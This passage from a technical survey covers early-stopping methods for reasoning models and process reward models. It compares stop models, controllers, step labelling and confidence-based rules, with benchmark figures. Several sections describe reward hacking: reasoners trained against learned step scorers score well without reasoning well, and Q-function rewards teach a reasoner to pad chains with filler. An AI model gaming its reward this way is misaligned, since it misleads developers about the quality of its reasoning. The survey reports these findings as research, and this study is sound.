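Savings are largest on easy problems and with the DeepSeek model, where the reasoner overthinks most. Some of DRPO-7B's reasoning could still be cut, even though it was trained for brevity. *OS-Pruner* summarises its results using the best penalty for continued reasoning on each benchmark, which makes the trade-off look better than it would be for a user who has to pick one penalty in advance. For the DeepSeek model, that penalty is 0.00005 on school arithmetic but 0 on AIME.

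Stopping early can improve the objective even when it lowers accuracy, provided the penalty per token is high enough. With a penalty of 0.00005, the DeepSeek model lost 0.068 in accuracy on AIME but saved 3,461 tokens, which reduced the total penalty by 0.173. With a penalty of 0.00001, it lost 0.023 in accuracy and saved 1,312 tokens, which reduced the total penalty by only 0.013. At this lower penalty, it and the other two reasoners would all have scored slightly higher on the objective for AIME by never stopping early. One possible reason is that excluding unfinished chains from the training data also removed many of the hardest problems.

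The most direct test of the theorem compares OS-Pruner with a classifier that has the same architecture but learns to predict whether the forced answer is correct, and stops at a fixed threshold. With the DeepSeek reasoner on MATH-500, the classifier reached 76.9 percent accuracy with 2,247 tokens at a threshold of 0.70, while OS-Pruner reached 80.7 percent with 1,776 tokens at a token penalty of 0.00002. On AIME, the classifier reached 43.6 percent with 9,013 tokens at a threshold of 0.75, while OS-Pruner reached 44.6 percent with 7,969. OS-Pruner's advantage over other threshold methods was smaller for gpt-oss-20b. A fine-tuned version of FlashThink's text checker matched OS-Pruner on MATH-500, with 91.9 percent accuracy and 915 tokens against 91.7 percent and 916.

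The DeepSeek model's higher accuracy on MATH-500 comes mostly from the forced answers. When the model could write its answer freely, it scored 91.8 percent with full reasoning, rather than 77.4, and 88.6 percent with OS-Pruner at a penalty of 0.00001. On many problems with non-numerical answers, the model finishes the derivation in its answer, which it can't do when forced to give only a boxed answer. OS-Pruner still cut the output, including the answer, from 3,759 to 2,195 tokens. On school arithmetic with free answers, the token count fell by 48 percent, but accuracy also fell, from 90.6 to 84.6 percent.

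The payoff penalizes only tokens written before the stop, so reasoning that continues in the answer is not penalized. This also weakens the control over length that the penalty is supposed to give. At a penalty of 0.0001 per token on AIME, the DeepSeek model wrote only 3,601 tokens of reasoning but then 5,220 tokens of answer, so the total fell by just 14 percent. In the same setting, gpt-oss-20b wrote 126 tokens of answer.

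### A discount factor for agents

Oh and Lee train StreamStop, their stop model for agents, with the same kind of exact sum, but with a discount factor γ instead of the token price. The expected payoff is the sum over checkpoints t of q_t × γ^t × y_t, where the agreement label y_t is 1 if the action at checkpoint t matches the fully reasoned action and 0 otherwise.

Waiting from checkpoint t_1 to checkpoint t_2 is worthwhile if it multiplies the probability of agreement by at least (1/γ)^(t_2 − t_1). With γ = 0.99, waiting ten more checkpoints, or 160 tokens, has to raise the probability by a factor of about 1.106. An increase from 0.10 to 0.111 is enough, but a probability of 0.80 has to reach 0.885, and no increase from 0.95 is enough because the probability would have to exceed 1. A fixed penalty per token would require the same absolute gain in all three cases. The discount therefore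 makes the stop model wait for smaller gains when agreement is unlikely than when it is already likely.

The four-checkpoint example also works with a discount, if we treat its accuracies as probabilities of agreement. At StreamStop's spacing, 500 tokens span about 31 checkpoints. With γ = 0.99, the four stops have values of 0.22, 0.32, 0.35 and 0.26, so the third is again the best. With γ = 0.98, the values are 0.16, 0.17, 0.14 and 0.07, and the second is the best.

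StreamStop avoids the collapse into never stopping by setting its initial probabilities so that it is equally likely to stop first at any checkpoint of the longest possible chain. With four checkpoints, the stop probabilities are 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, so q, the probability of stopping first at a given checkpoint, is always 0.25. Every checkpoint therefore gets some training signal from the start. The trainable network has only 263,330 parameters.

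Reading the reasoning improves the stop decision. On recorded decisions with equal token budgets, StreamStop chose a prefix with the right action 94.1 percent of the time, averaged over four combinations of reasoner and environment. A version given only how far the reasoning had progressed did so 89.6 percent of the time.

Success in the environments themselves is less consistent. In the online shop, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen reasoner completed 42.8 percent of tasks with StreamStop and 39.0 percent with a fixed limit on reasoning length, using about the same number of tokens. A Nemotron reasoner did slightly better with StreamStop than with full reasoning (36.3 against 34.5 percent) and used 39 percent fewer tokens. But in the simulated science tasks, the Qwen reasoner completed 50.1 percent with a fixed limit, using 12,562 tokens, and 49.2 percent with StreamStop, using 21,665.

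Part of the explanation may be that StreamStop's payoff measures agreement with the fully reasoned action, but a different action can serve the task equally well. The exact sum also covers only one decision at a time. If an early stop leads to a different action, the agent reaches a page it might never have reached with full reasoning. Oh and Lee trained only on episodes that had succeeded with full reasoning, so the stop model may have seen few such pages.

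### A controller with four actions

Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, give the separate model more to do than stop the reasoning. Their controller, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, reads the problem and the reasoning at paragraph ends and chooses one of four actions:

- Continue: add nothing.
- Fast think: add a sentence asking the reasoner to keep to the essential derivation.
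- Skip think: add a sentence asking for the minimum necessary reasoning before the answer.
- Stop think: add a sentence telling the reasoner to state its conclusion briefly and close the reasoning.

The reasoner is still frozen, but the added sentences change what it writes next, so a recorded chain no longer shows what would have followed. This violates Nguyen and colleagues' condition for replaying saved chains, that the method must not modify the ongoing reasoning. The exact sum therefore cannot be computed, and the controller has to learn from new chains written under its control.

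For each training problem, MetaCtrl generates eight controlled chains and grades their final answers. A wrong answer earns −1. A correct answer earns 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for brevity:

bonus = 0.5 × (L_max − L) / (L_max − L_min)

L is the length of the chain, and L_max and L_min are the longest and shortest lengths among the correct chains for that problem. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only four chains: three correct ones with 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, and a wrong one with 500. Their rewards are 1.5, 1.25, 1 and −1, with a mean of 0.69. Training then makes the actions in each chain more likely if its reward is above the mean and less likely if it is below. (This method is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO.)

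Under this reward, a short wrong answer can never score higher than a long correct one. But the bonus for each token saved depends on how much the correct chains vary in length. If they range from 1,000 to 1,100 tokens, saving 100 tokens adds 0.5 to the reward, and if they range from 1,000 to 11,000, the same bonus requires saving 10,000. A user who wants a different balance between accuracy and length has to train another controller. When Wen and colleagues doubled the maximum bonus, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.0 to 82.0 percent, and the reduction in tokens grew from 42.5 to 55.1 percent.

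With the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoner used in training, average accuracy over four mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 53.3 to 59.0 percent, and output fell by 47.3 percent. The same controller also worked with reasoners that were not used in training. With Qwen3-14B, average accuracy on a similar set rose from 71.0 to 74.1 percent with 53.7 percent fewer tokens. With a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, accuracy stayed nearly the same, falling from 62.3 to 62.1 percent, with 45.6 percent fewer tokens.

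The reductions in token use are large and consistent, but the accuracy gains are less certain. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Wen and colleagues' controller scored 56.7 percent against 50.0 for full reasoning, a difference of two problems. They took many of their comparison figures from earlier papers, apparently including those for full reasoning. Four other versions of the controller, trained with different reward values, scored between 30.7 and 44.0 percent, so the 56.7 may be partly due to luck.

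Training mainly taught the controller to intervene less. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, before training, it chose "fast think" 86.9 percent of the time and "continue" 0.6 percent. After training, it chose "continue" 77.2 percent of the time, and accuracy rose. Large general-purpose models given the same instructions but no such training did worse as controllers. The best of them reached 84.6 percent on MATH-500, slightly below the 85.2 percent the reasoner scored without a controller.

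"Stop think" made up only 1.5 to 7.8 percent of decisions across 12 combinations of reasoner and benchmark, and in 10 of these "skip think" was the most common intervention. These percentages understate the role of stopping, because a chain that stops at its 20th decision has a stop rate of only 5 percent. Even so, much of the saving probably comes from prompting the reasoner to write more briefly, which a stop model can't do. Running a second language model takes memory and time, but the shorter chains saved more time than it added. With the controller and Qwen3-8B sharing one GPU, the average MATH-500 problem took 16 seconds instead of 32.

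## Why intermediate steps are hard to judge

MetaCtrl's training has a weakness that all outcome feedback shares. When a controlled chain ends in a wrong answer, training makes every action in it less likely, including the good ones, because the reward doesn't show which action caused the error. A score for every step would show this. A process reward model, which learns to give such scores, can also pick the best of several solutions, guide a search, or signal that a chain has gone wrong and that more tokens are unlikely to help.

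Step labels should help most on hard problems. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that one more failed adds little information. Step labels show where the first error is and that the steps before it were right.

### Two early experiments

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of training a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. One version imitated complete written solutions, which is a form of process feedback. The other used outcome feedback, training on its own solutions that reached the right answer. When each version answered by majority vote over 96 attempts, the error rates were similar, at 22.3 percent with process feedback and 23.5 percent with outcome feedback.

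Among solutions that reached the right answer, human raters found at least one wrong step in 11.4 percent of those from the first version and 19.8 percent of those from the second. In one case, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days. It correctly found that he uses 6 a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12.

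These rates are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8 percent rate would be 7.9 percent if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7 percent if one rater was enough. However, process feedback also led to fewer reasoning errors when a reward model chose among the solutions.

Outcome feedback could reduce reasoning errors indirectly. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only on whether final answers were right. Its scores still agreed with human labels of individual steps 85 percent of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77 percent of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. Using this reward model instead of the answer key for reinforcement learning lowered the rate of reasoning errors from 12.4 to 5.5 percent.

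*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) used harder competition problems from the MATH dataset and far more feedback. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. A reward model trained on these labels selected a correct solution from 1,860 candidates per problem for 78.2 percent of 500 test problems. A reward model trained on final answers reached 72.4 percent, and a majority vote reached 69.6 percent.

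The two training sets differed in that the step labels concentrated on wrong solutions that looked convincing, while the outcome model trained on about ten times as much data. A second experiment removed this difference by training small reward models on identical solutions, which the large process reward model labelled in place of humans. Process feedback again gave better results. Lightman and colleagues believe that Uesato's group saw no such advantage in final answers because it had too few step labels. Both of their experiments tested only how well a reward model selects finished solutions, and neither used the reward model to train the model that wrote them.

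Since then, many developers have replaced human step labels with automatic ones, and DeepSeek gave up on step scores for R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the reasons DeepSeek reported. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether it is correct. A learned step scorer also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", where the reasoner learns to score well without reasoning well, and the scorer must be retrained repeatedly to stay up to date.

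### What counts as a step, and as a good one

Solutions usually have paragraph breaks, but models place them inconsistently. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test of 3,400 mathematical solutions in which a model has to find the first wrong step. Some of the solutions consisted of many short fragments, and others packed several deductions into one paragraph, so a language model moved the breaks to give each paragraph one complete step before experts labelled the solutions. Lightman's group instead fine-tuned its model to write one step per line. Both methods work for tidy solutions, but the steps are less obvious in a long chain of reasoning with abandoned attempts.

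The way a solution is divided into steps can also change its score. Lightman et al. score a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its individual steps are correct. If each step has a probability of 0.98, a solution with 10 steps scores 0.82. The same solution divided into 30 steps scores 0.55, unless the reward model assigns higher probabilities to the smaller steps.

Even when the boundaries are clear, there are several ways to define a good step. The third paragraph of the pen problem checks that a customer who pays for 12 pens gets 3 free. The check is valid, but it adds nothing to the solution.

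- Uesato's annotators looked for the first "major mistake", meaning a step that is false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the solution. The check would pass.
- Lightman's labellers marked a step positive only if it was correct and made progress. The check would be neutral.
- The value function in the halter paper accepts only steps on the shortest proof, so it should reject the check.

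Later benchmarks divide the idea further. PRMBench groups step errors under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025).

The definition of a good step matters in practice. In the first phase of Lightman's project, labellers extended solutions one step at a time and could choose a neutral step if no candidate was positive. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable statements that made little progress. A reasoner can therefore keep writing valid steps indefinitely, so validity alone can't determine when it should stop. The three-way label at least separates valid steps that make progress from those that don't, and developers can decide later whether neutral steps count as good.

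### Steps after the first mistake

Suppose a solution calculates x = 2 when x should be 3, and the next five steps apply valid algebra to the wrong number. It is debatable whether those five steps are correct. ProcessBench avoids the question because its task is only to find the first error. Uesato's group treated all later steps as incorrect, and Lightman's labellers stopped at the first bad step.

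This convention suits solutions that proceed without backtracking, but reasoning models learn to check their steps and backtrack when an attempt fails, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. A model might try a substitution, find that it doesn't help, and solve the problem another way. If the substitution counts as the first error, the correction and everything after it count as incorrect or get no label. ProcessBench doesn't test this case directly, since its solutions come from ordinary Qwen and Llama models rather than reasoning models.

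If an error counts only when it is never retracted later in the chain, the label depends on text that isn't available to a scorer while the reasoner is still writing. The scorer would then have to predict whether the reasoner will notice the error, rather than judge the step itself.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Uesato's group expected that wrong steps in mathematics would rarely lead to right answers. ProcessBench supports this for easy problems. Among GSM8K solutions that an answer key would accept because the final answer was right, experts found a wrong step in only 3.5 percent. The share rose to 18.8 percent on MATH, and to 32.2 percent on OlympiadBench and 51.8 percent on Omni-MATH, which both contain olympiad problems. The solutions came from models available in 2024, so today's models may make fewer such errors on the same problems.

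Most of the step scorers in one test usually missed the wrong step when a solution still reached the right answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested scorers on ProcessBench solutions of this kind. Seven open scorers from other groups found the wrong step in about 10 to 28 percent of cases on average. The Qwen team's two final models, developed in the same paper, found it in 54 and 58 percent.

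A likely reason is that developers tune step scorers by how often they select a solution with the right answer. Four of the scorers had partly become outcome scorers. In more than 40 percent of cases, each gave its lowest score in a solution to the last step, which usually states the answer.

Uesato's group recommends outcome feedback where software or a user can check answers reliably, since a wrong step then does little harm. Wrong steps matter more in teaching, where the student needs the explanation, and for questions where a reader can trust the answer only by following the argument.

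### What expert labels cost

The annotators for ProcessBench had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, but they still hesitated over olympiad problems until they received reference solutions. Three experts labelled each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. The team discarded the solutions that never got three matching labels, which were about 30 percent of the total. The first three experts had agreed on the first error in only 47.8 percent of the remaining erroneous Omni-MATH solutions.

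Other projects also discarded labels. Uesato's group removed about 20 percent of its labels because the annotators agreed too rarely or the problem was ambiguous. Lightman's group collected nearly 1.1 million labels and trained on about 800,000 after removing those from quality checks and unfinished work. It accepted only annotators who agreed with the researchers on at least 75 percent of test questions.

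A strong language model may be able to replace the experts. With only a prompt, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench in 2024, while the best process reward model in the Qwen team's comparison scored 78.3. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on erroneous solutions and accuracy on correct ones. Language models have since become much better at mathematics, so the cost of labels is probably becoming less of a problem in that field. But even with more capable judges, it would still be unclear what a step is and which steps count as good.

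Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* that language models judge complex reasoning more consistently, and agree more with people, when they compare two pieces of it than when they score one. Their system therefore generates six candidates for the next step and has the model compare them in pairs. The candidates with the most and fewest wins form a preference pair for DPO. After three rounds of this training, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH rose from 69.5 to 73.3 percent. With an earlier method, in which the model scores whole solutions, it rose from 69.0 to 70.2 percent.

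A comparison only ranks the candidates. The best of six may still be wrong, and if all six are good, one still becomes the rejected example unless they tie. The ranking also doesn't show whether the reasoner needs another step.

### Labels from sampled continuations

The most common automatic method judges a step by the answers it leads to, not by whether the step itself is valid. Software cuts a solution off after the step, has a language model finish it several times, and counts how many completions reach the correct answer. The share that do is the step's soft label. With the hard label that the Qwen team used, a step counts as correct if at least one completion reaches the correct answer.

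The Qwen team used eight continuations per step, which gives a noisy estimate. If a continuation succeeds with probability p, the soft label has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/8), and the hard label is "correct" with probability 1 − (1 − p)^8.

| Chance that one continuation succeeds | Standard error of the soft label | Chance that the hard label is "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 15% |
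| 0.10 | 0.11 | 57% |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 90% |
| 0.50 | 0.18 | 99.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | Almost 100% |

Changes from one step to the next are even harder to measure. If a step lowers the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.5, the difference between the two soft labels has a standard error of about 0.25, more than twice the change. Reducing this error to 0.05 would take about 200 continuations from each prefix.

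Errors in hard labels accumulate over a solution. Suppose a problem is so difficult that only a quarter of continuations succeed, even after valid steps. Each valid step then has a 10 percent chance of being labeled incorrect, and a solution with ten valid steps has a 65 percent chance of containing at least one mislabeled step.

More samples would reduce the noise, but the labels would still depend on what the reasoner does after the step. In the pen problem, the second paragraph correctly finds that the customer pays for 12 pens. If the reasoner later misreads the offer in half of its continuations, the soft label for this correct paragraph is only about 0.5. The fourth paragraph misreads the offer, but it gets a high label if the reasoner usually notices the mistake and returns to 36. A stronger reasoner would give the same two paragraphs different labels.

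The Qwen team compared three sources of labels by training a 7-billion-parameter scorer on each. The third column is the ProcessBench score for finding errors, and the last is the average accuracy when the scorer picks one of eight solutions:

| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Finding the first error | Picking one of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
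| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The order reverses between the two tests, with human labels best for finding errors and sampled continuations best for picking solutions with the right answer. The differences in the last column are small, and a majority vote over the eight solutions beat all three, at 66.2 percent. But the reversal makes sense, because a sampled label estimates the chance of a right answer, while a human label describes the step itself.

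Zhang and colleagues at Qwen then kept only the solutions in which the first error was at the same step according to both the sampled labels and a language model judge. Training on the remaining data, about 40 percent of the total, gave much better results on ProcessBench than training on all the sampled labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter scorer used this filter and reached 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6 percent when picking one of eight solutions.

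*AutoPSV* (2024) labels steps without generating continuations. It first trains a model on final answers to estimate, from the steps so far, the chance of a correct result. If this estimate falls sharply from one step to the next, it labels the new step incorrect. This takes less compute, but the label still depends on the step's expected effect on the final answer.

Scorers trained on human labels are still better at finding errors. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a scorer trained on automatic pseudo-labels did very poorly on ProcessBench. The paper's new method did better than ordinary training on step labels, but the Qwen team's scorer, which was trained on a large additional set of step labels, had the best overall result.

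### When the reasoner learns to please the scorer

A scorer that works well on ordinary solutions can fail once a reasoning model trains against it. Training makes high-scoring text more common, including text that the scorer overrates. The DeepSeek-R1 report warns that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek-R1's developers used fixed rules, such as comparing the answer with a key.

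Lightman's group saw no such failure when it used its scorer only to select solutions. Its scorer's advantage over the outcome model kept growing up to 1,860 candidates. Selection is a milder test, though, because the scorer doesn't change how the solutions are generated.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, attribute much of the problem to ordinary scorers rating each step in isolation. A chain of reasoning can then score well without getting closer to a correct answer. In their reinforcement learning experiments, scores from existing reward models kept rising while accuracy fell.

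Their alternative, conditional reward modelling, estimates h_t, the probability that step t is the first to go wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. The probability that nothing has gone wrong by step t is then

S_t = (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_t)

and the reward for step t is ln(1 − h_t). The rewards add up to the logarithm of S at the end of the chain, which the model treats as the probability of a correct answer. If three steps have h values of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, S falls from 0.95 to 0.855 and then to 0.513. The rewards are −0.05, −0.11 and −0.51, so the third step gets most of the blame.

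To train the model, the researchers raise the final S for solutions with a right answer and lower it for the others. For wrong solutions, they also raise the probability that the first error occurs at the labelled step. When the scores guided a search on MATH-500 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 100 initial candidates, accuracy was 64.1 percent, versus 61.1 percent for the best competing scorer. In reinforcement learning, the model was more resistant to reward hacking, and its results were about as good as those from training on an answer key.

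The method still simplifies how reasoning works. It defines a wrong state as one from which the chain can no longer reach the right answer, so S can only stay the same or fall. When a reasoner finds and corrects an error, its chance of success rises, but S can't rise with it. The definition also implies that every solution with a right answer was correct throughout, but ProcessBench found errors in about half of the Omni-MATH solutions that had right answers. S also can't serve as a stopping score by itself, because it equals 1 before the reasoner has written anything.

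### Is outcome feedback harder to learn from?

Because step labels have so many problems, a developer might use only outcomes instead. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that this increases the amount of data needed only to a limited extent.

In this setting, each step of a reasoning chain earns a reward. Process feedback gives the reward for every step, while outcome feedback gives only the total. The method fits a function that assigns a reward to each step so that the sums match the observed totals as closely as possible. Training then uses these estimates as if they were process feedback.

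The theorem limits the error that this causes when one uses the estimated rewards to evaluate a new policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × ln(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded chains, and |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration. C, which measures coverage, is the largest factor by which the new policy is more likely than the old one to reach some situation and take some action there. For a fixed error, n has to grow with H³, so doubling the number of steps requires up to eight times as many chains. This growth is polynomial, whereas earlier analyses allowed for exponential growth.

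The result is surprising because a function could rate one step 0.5 too high and another 0.5 too low and still get the total right. But suppose that two different openings lead to the same situation, and that either of two endings can follow it. If the function gets the total right for all four combinations, both openings must have the same error, and both endings must have the opposite error. The errors then cancel however a new policy mixes these openings and endings.

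The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The recorded chains are independent samples from one fixed policy.
- The true reward function is among the candidates.
- The total is the sum of the step rewards.
- The next situation and the reward depend only on the current situation and action.
- The recorded chains cover the situations that the new policy reaches.

The coverage assumption is hard to meet for language models. If the situation is the whole text so far, only one opening leads to it, and the argument about mixing openings no longer helps. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage must then hold for entire chains. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of 20 steps in some chain, C is at least 2^20, or about a million. Guarantees for process feedback depend on the same C, so the comparison still holds, but both guarantees may then require more data than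 anyone could collect.

The theorem is also consistent with Lightman's results, since a factor of H³ allows a large practical advantage. Jia and colleagues suggest that any remaining gap comes from the training algorithms. The theorem doesn't cover the reasoning errors that Uesato's group counted. The face mask solution gets full marks for its answer despite a nonsensical step, so no method could recover the human verdict on that step from the answer's score alone.

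One way to reward a reasoning step is to sample continuations from it and measure the share that end correctly. This share estimates what reinforcement learning calls the Q-function, the expected final result after taking that step. Jia and colleagues prove that using the Q-function as a step reward can lead to a worse policy. For example, suppose a reasoner has an 80 percent chance of success and writes ten filler paragraphs that don't change it. Each paragraph earns 0.8, for a total of 8, so the reasoner learns to add filler.

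The advantage avoids this flaw because it is the expected result after the step minus the expected result before it, so each filler paragraph scores 0. Jia and colleagues prove that maximising the advantage of any fixed policy leads to the same best policy as maximising the true reward. But estimating the advantage requires the difference between two success rates, which eight continuations measure poorly.

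### What changes when only the stop matters

A stop model avoids several of these problems because it doesn't require anyone to judge individual steps. Its labels come from forced answers, which can be graded against an answer key without an expert reading the chain. Paragraph boundaries only determine where the reasoner may stop, so a badly placed one can waste tokens or delay a stop, but nobody has to decide whether the paragraph was valid or useful. Corrected mistakes need no special rule because the forced answer changes from wrong to right. As long as the reasoner stays frozen, it also can't learn to write text that influences the stop model in its favor.

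Checking answers against a key doesn't catch right answers reached through wrong steps. A lucky guess at an early checkpoint counts as correct, so the stop model can learn to stop where the reasoning doesn't support the answer. Without an answer key, the labels have to come from a judge, which adds cost, and judges can disagree. If the judge is a learned reward model, the stop model can also exploit the judge's errors, but only by choosing among answers the reasoner would give anyway.

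Sampling noise also remains, because a recorded chain gives only one sample of what the reasoner would achieve with more tokens, whereas the Qwen team used eight. Training on many chains reduces this noise only if the stop model can recognise similar prefixes.

A stop model needs labels that depend on what the reasoner does later, even though this dependence makes sampled labels poor judgements of a step. If the reasoner tends to spoil a correct answer by checking it again, the stop model should stop it, even though another reasoner would benefit from the same check. The stop model therefore has to learn how one particular reasoner behaves, and its labels become outdated when that reasoner changes.

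## Alternatives: simple rules and retraining the reasoner

A stop model that needs new labels whenever the reasoner changes is worth maintaining only if its benefits justify the extra work. Two alternatives seem to take less work. Software can end the chain by a fixed rule, which requires no training, or developers can train the reasoner to end its own reasoning sooner.

### Stopping at a confident answer

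*Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) proposed DEER, a rule that later work often uses as a baseline. Whenever the reasoner writes "Wait", DEER replaces that word with a request for a boxed answer. It then averages the probabilities of the most likely token at each position in the answer. If the average is above 0.95, the reasoning ends. Otherwise DEER discards the answer, puts the "Wait" back and lets the reasoner continue.

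On four mathematics and science benchmarks, DEER shortened the output of four distilled DeepSeek models by 30 to 43 percent and raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. The savings have held up better than the accuracy gains. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026) tested DEER on four other reasoners and found that average accuracy fell by 1.0 to 3.7 points. One likely reason is that this study also forced an answer from full chains that hit the token limit. In an example from the original DEER paper, the model with full reasoning kept checking its work and never answered, which gave DEER an advantage there because it always extracts an answer.

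Averaging also works poorly for long answers. Suppose one token in an answer has a probability of 0.6 and all the others have 0.99. The average is 0.89 for a four-token answer, so DEER continues, but 0.98 for a 40-token answer, so DEER stops. Yang and colleagues saw this in programming tasks, where predictable lines of code outweigh the few tokens that matter.

### Giving up on a chain that is going nowhere

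DEER can't end a chain whose answers stay uncertain, and those chains are long. With Qwen3-4B on AIME problems, chains that ended in a wrong answer averaged more than 25,000 tokens, compared with 12,000 for chains that ended in a right answer. The chains with wrong answers resemble the hopeless prefix in OS-Pruner's proof, where a confidence threshold can't detect that more reasoning won't help.

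CoDE-Stop, the rule that Hosseini and colleagues developed, adds a second reason to stop. Let c_i be the confidence in the forced answer at check i, and T_i the number of tokens up to that point. A check counts as unstable if

2c_i − c_{i−1} < 0.55

The left side is the confidence that the next check would have if the latest change repeated. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 gives 0.50, which is unstable. A rise from 0.20 to 0.40 gives 0.60, which is stable even though the confidence is lower. At check k, the score is the sum of ln(T_k / T_i) + 1 over every unstable check i so far, and the chain ends when the score reaches a limit. At 4,000 tokens, an unstable check at 500 tokens adds ln 8 + 1, or 3.08, while one at 4,000 tokens adds only 1. Early checks count for more because confidence separates right from wrong chains best near the start and later rises in both.

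Like DEER, CoDE-Stop stops at a confident answer, with a threshold that rises to 0.95 over the first two checks. Averaged over four benchmarks, it used 4 to 8 percent fewer tokens than DEER, but its accuracy was 0.5 to 1.5 points lower. Those figures alone don't show that CoDE-Stop is better, since lowering DEER's threshold would also save tokens and reduce accuracy. In a more informative test, which compared the rules at equal accuracy, CoDE-Stop used fewer tokens on wrong chains.

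It is less clear how much of this reduction comes from changes in confidence during reasoning. Capping DEER at 40 reasoning steps achieved part of it. When Hosseini and colleagues rescaled the weights so that longer chains no longer built up higher scores, the savings almost disappeared, so much of the signal seems to come from chain length. The limit also has to be scaled to the typical number of reasoning steps in each benchmark, so a service that receives both arithmetic and graduate-level physics questions has no obvious value to use.

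### Asking the reasoner whether it has done enough

*When Is Thinking Enough?* (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents DTSR, which is close to FlashThink's check except that the reasoner checks its own work. When the reasoner writes "Wait", "Alternatively" or a similar phrase, and at least 64 tokens have passed since the last check, software copies the question and the reasoning into a fresh prompt. The same model then scores from 0 to 100 how sufficient the reasoning is, and the reasoning ends only at a score of 100. DTSR doesn't force answers, so it suits code and open-ended questions, where there is no short answer to test for confidence or agreement.

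DTSR shortened the output of three Qwen3 reasoners by 29 to 35 percent over five benchmarks, and average accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.4 points. When Xiang and colleagues asked for the score in the middle of the chain instead of in a fresh prompt, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 95.0 to 94.2 percent and the length rose from 2,247 to 3,254 tokens. The weights were identical, so the better judgements came from presenting the reasoning as a finished text to assess.

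They also examined why DEER struggles with Qwen3 models, which tend to be confident in wrong answers. For these models, DEER has an extra condition: after the forced answer, the reasoner must itself write the end-of-reasoning token. Without this condition, accuracy dropped. With only this condition, and no confidence threshold, accuracy was higher than with the threshold alone. (This doesn't contradict Brown and colleagues' finding that the token's probability says little about whether an answer will last. They measured it in the ordinary chain, not after a forced answer.)

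### What the checks cost

Papers on early stopping often report only the reasoning tokens that remain. Hosseini and colleagues also counted the tokens that each rule spent on its checks. These are their averages for Qwen3-4B on four benchmarks:

| Rule | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens | Tokens including checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 78.4% | 8,344 | 8,344 |
| DEER | 77.4% | 6,176 | 6,294 |
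| CoDE-Stop | 76.9% | 5,865 | 5,960 |
| EAT | 73.6% | 6,547 | 6,777 |
| Think or Not | 69.8% | 6,595 | 11,668 |
| Repeated answers | 51.1% | 2,051 | 3,191 |

EAT appends the end-of-reasoning token, measures how uncertain the next token is, and stops when that uncertainty stabilizes. Think or Not uses a measure from information theory, but its checks turn a saving of 21 percent into an overrun of 40 percent. DEER's checks add only 2 percent. The rule that waits for repeated answers stops far too early here, which fits the earlier examples where forced answers agreed on an intermediate result.

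Generating fewer tokens doesn't always save time, and published timings of DEER vary widely. Yang and colleagues measured responses 43 to 47 percent faster than full reasoning. On MATH-500, Xiang and colleagues found that DEER took 4.2 seconds, compared with 3.1 for full reasoning and 1.9 for DTSR. But in their DEER runs, all problems in a batch had to finish generating before any check began, whereas DTSR mixed checks with generation. Dong and colleagues used a server that mixes requests in this way and keeps earlier computations in memory. For rules with up to 14 checks, the time per generated token stayed within 2 percent of that for full reasoning. So the slowdown probably comes from the serving software rather than from checking itself.

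### A learned rule against simple ones

Dong and colleagues also ran the fairest test of whether learning helps, because they held every rule to the same standard. They call a question lost if full reasoning answers it correctly and the early stop doesn't. Results on a calibration set had to show, with 95 percent confidence, that each rule loses at most 5 percent of questions. This requires at least 59 calibration questions, because a rule that really lost 5 percent would lose none of 59 questions with probability 0.95^59, which is just under 0.05. Rules with some losses on the calibration set need more questions.

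Their learned rule, LearnStop, is a logistic regression on eight features, such as the token count, the confidence in the latest forced answer, how often answers have repeated, and how many backtracking words the chain contains. It competes with four rules that each use one signal: confidence, entropy, agreement, or a jump in confidence. The other competitor is a static budget, which cuts every chain at the same length and forces one answer. The table gives the percentage of tokens saved:

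| Questions and reasoner | Static budget | Single-signal rules | LearnStop |
|---|---|---|---|
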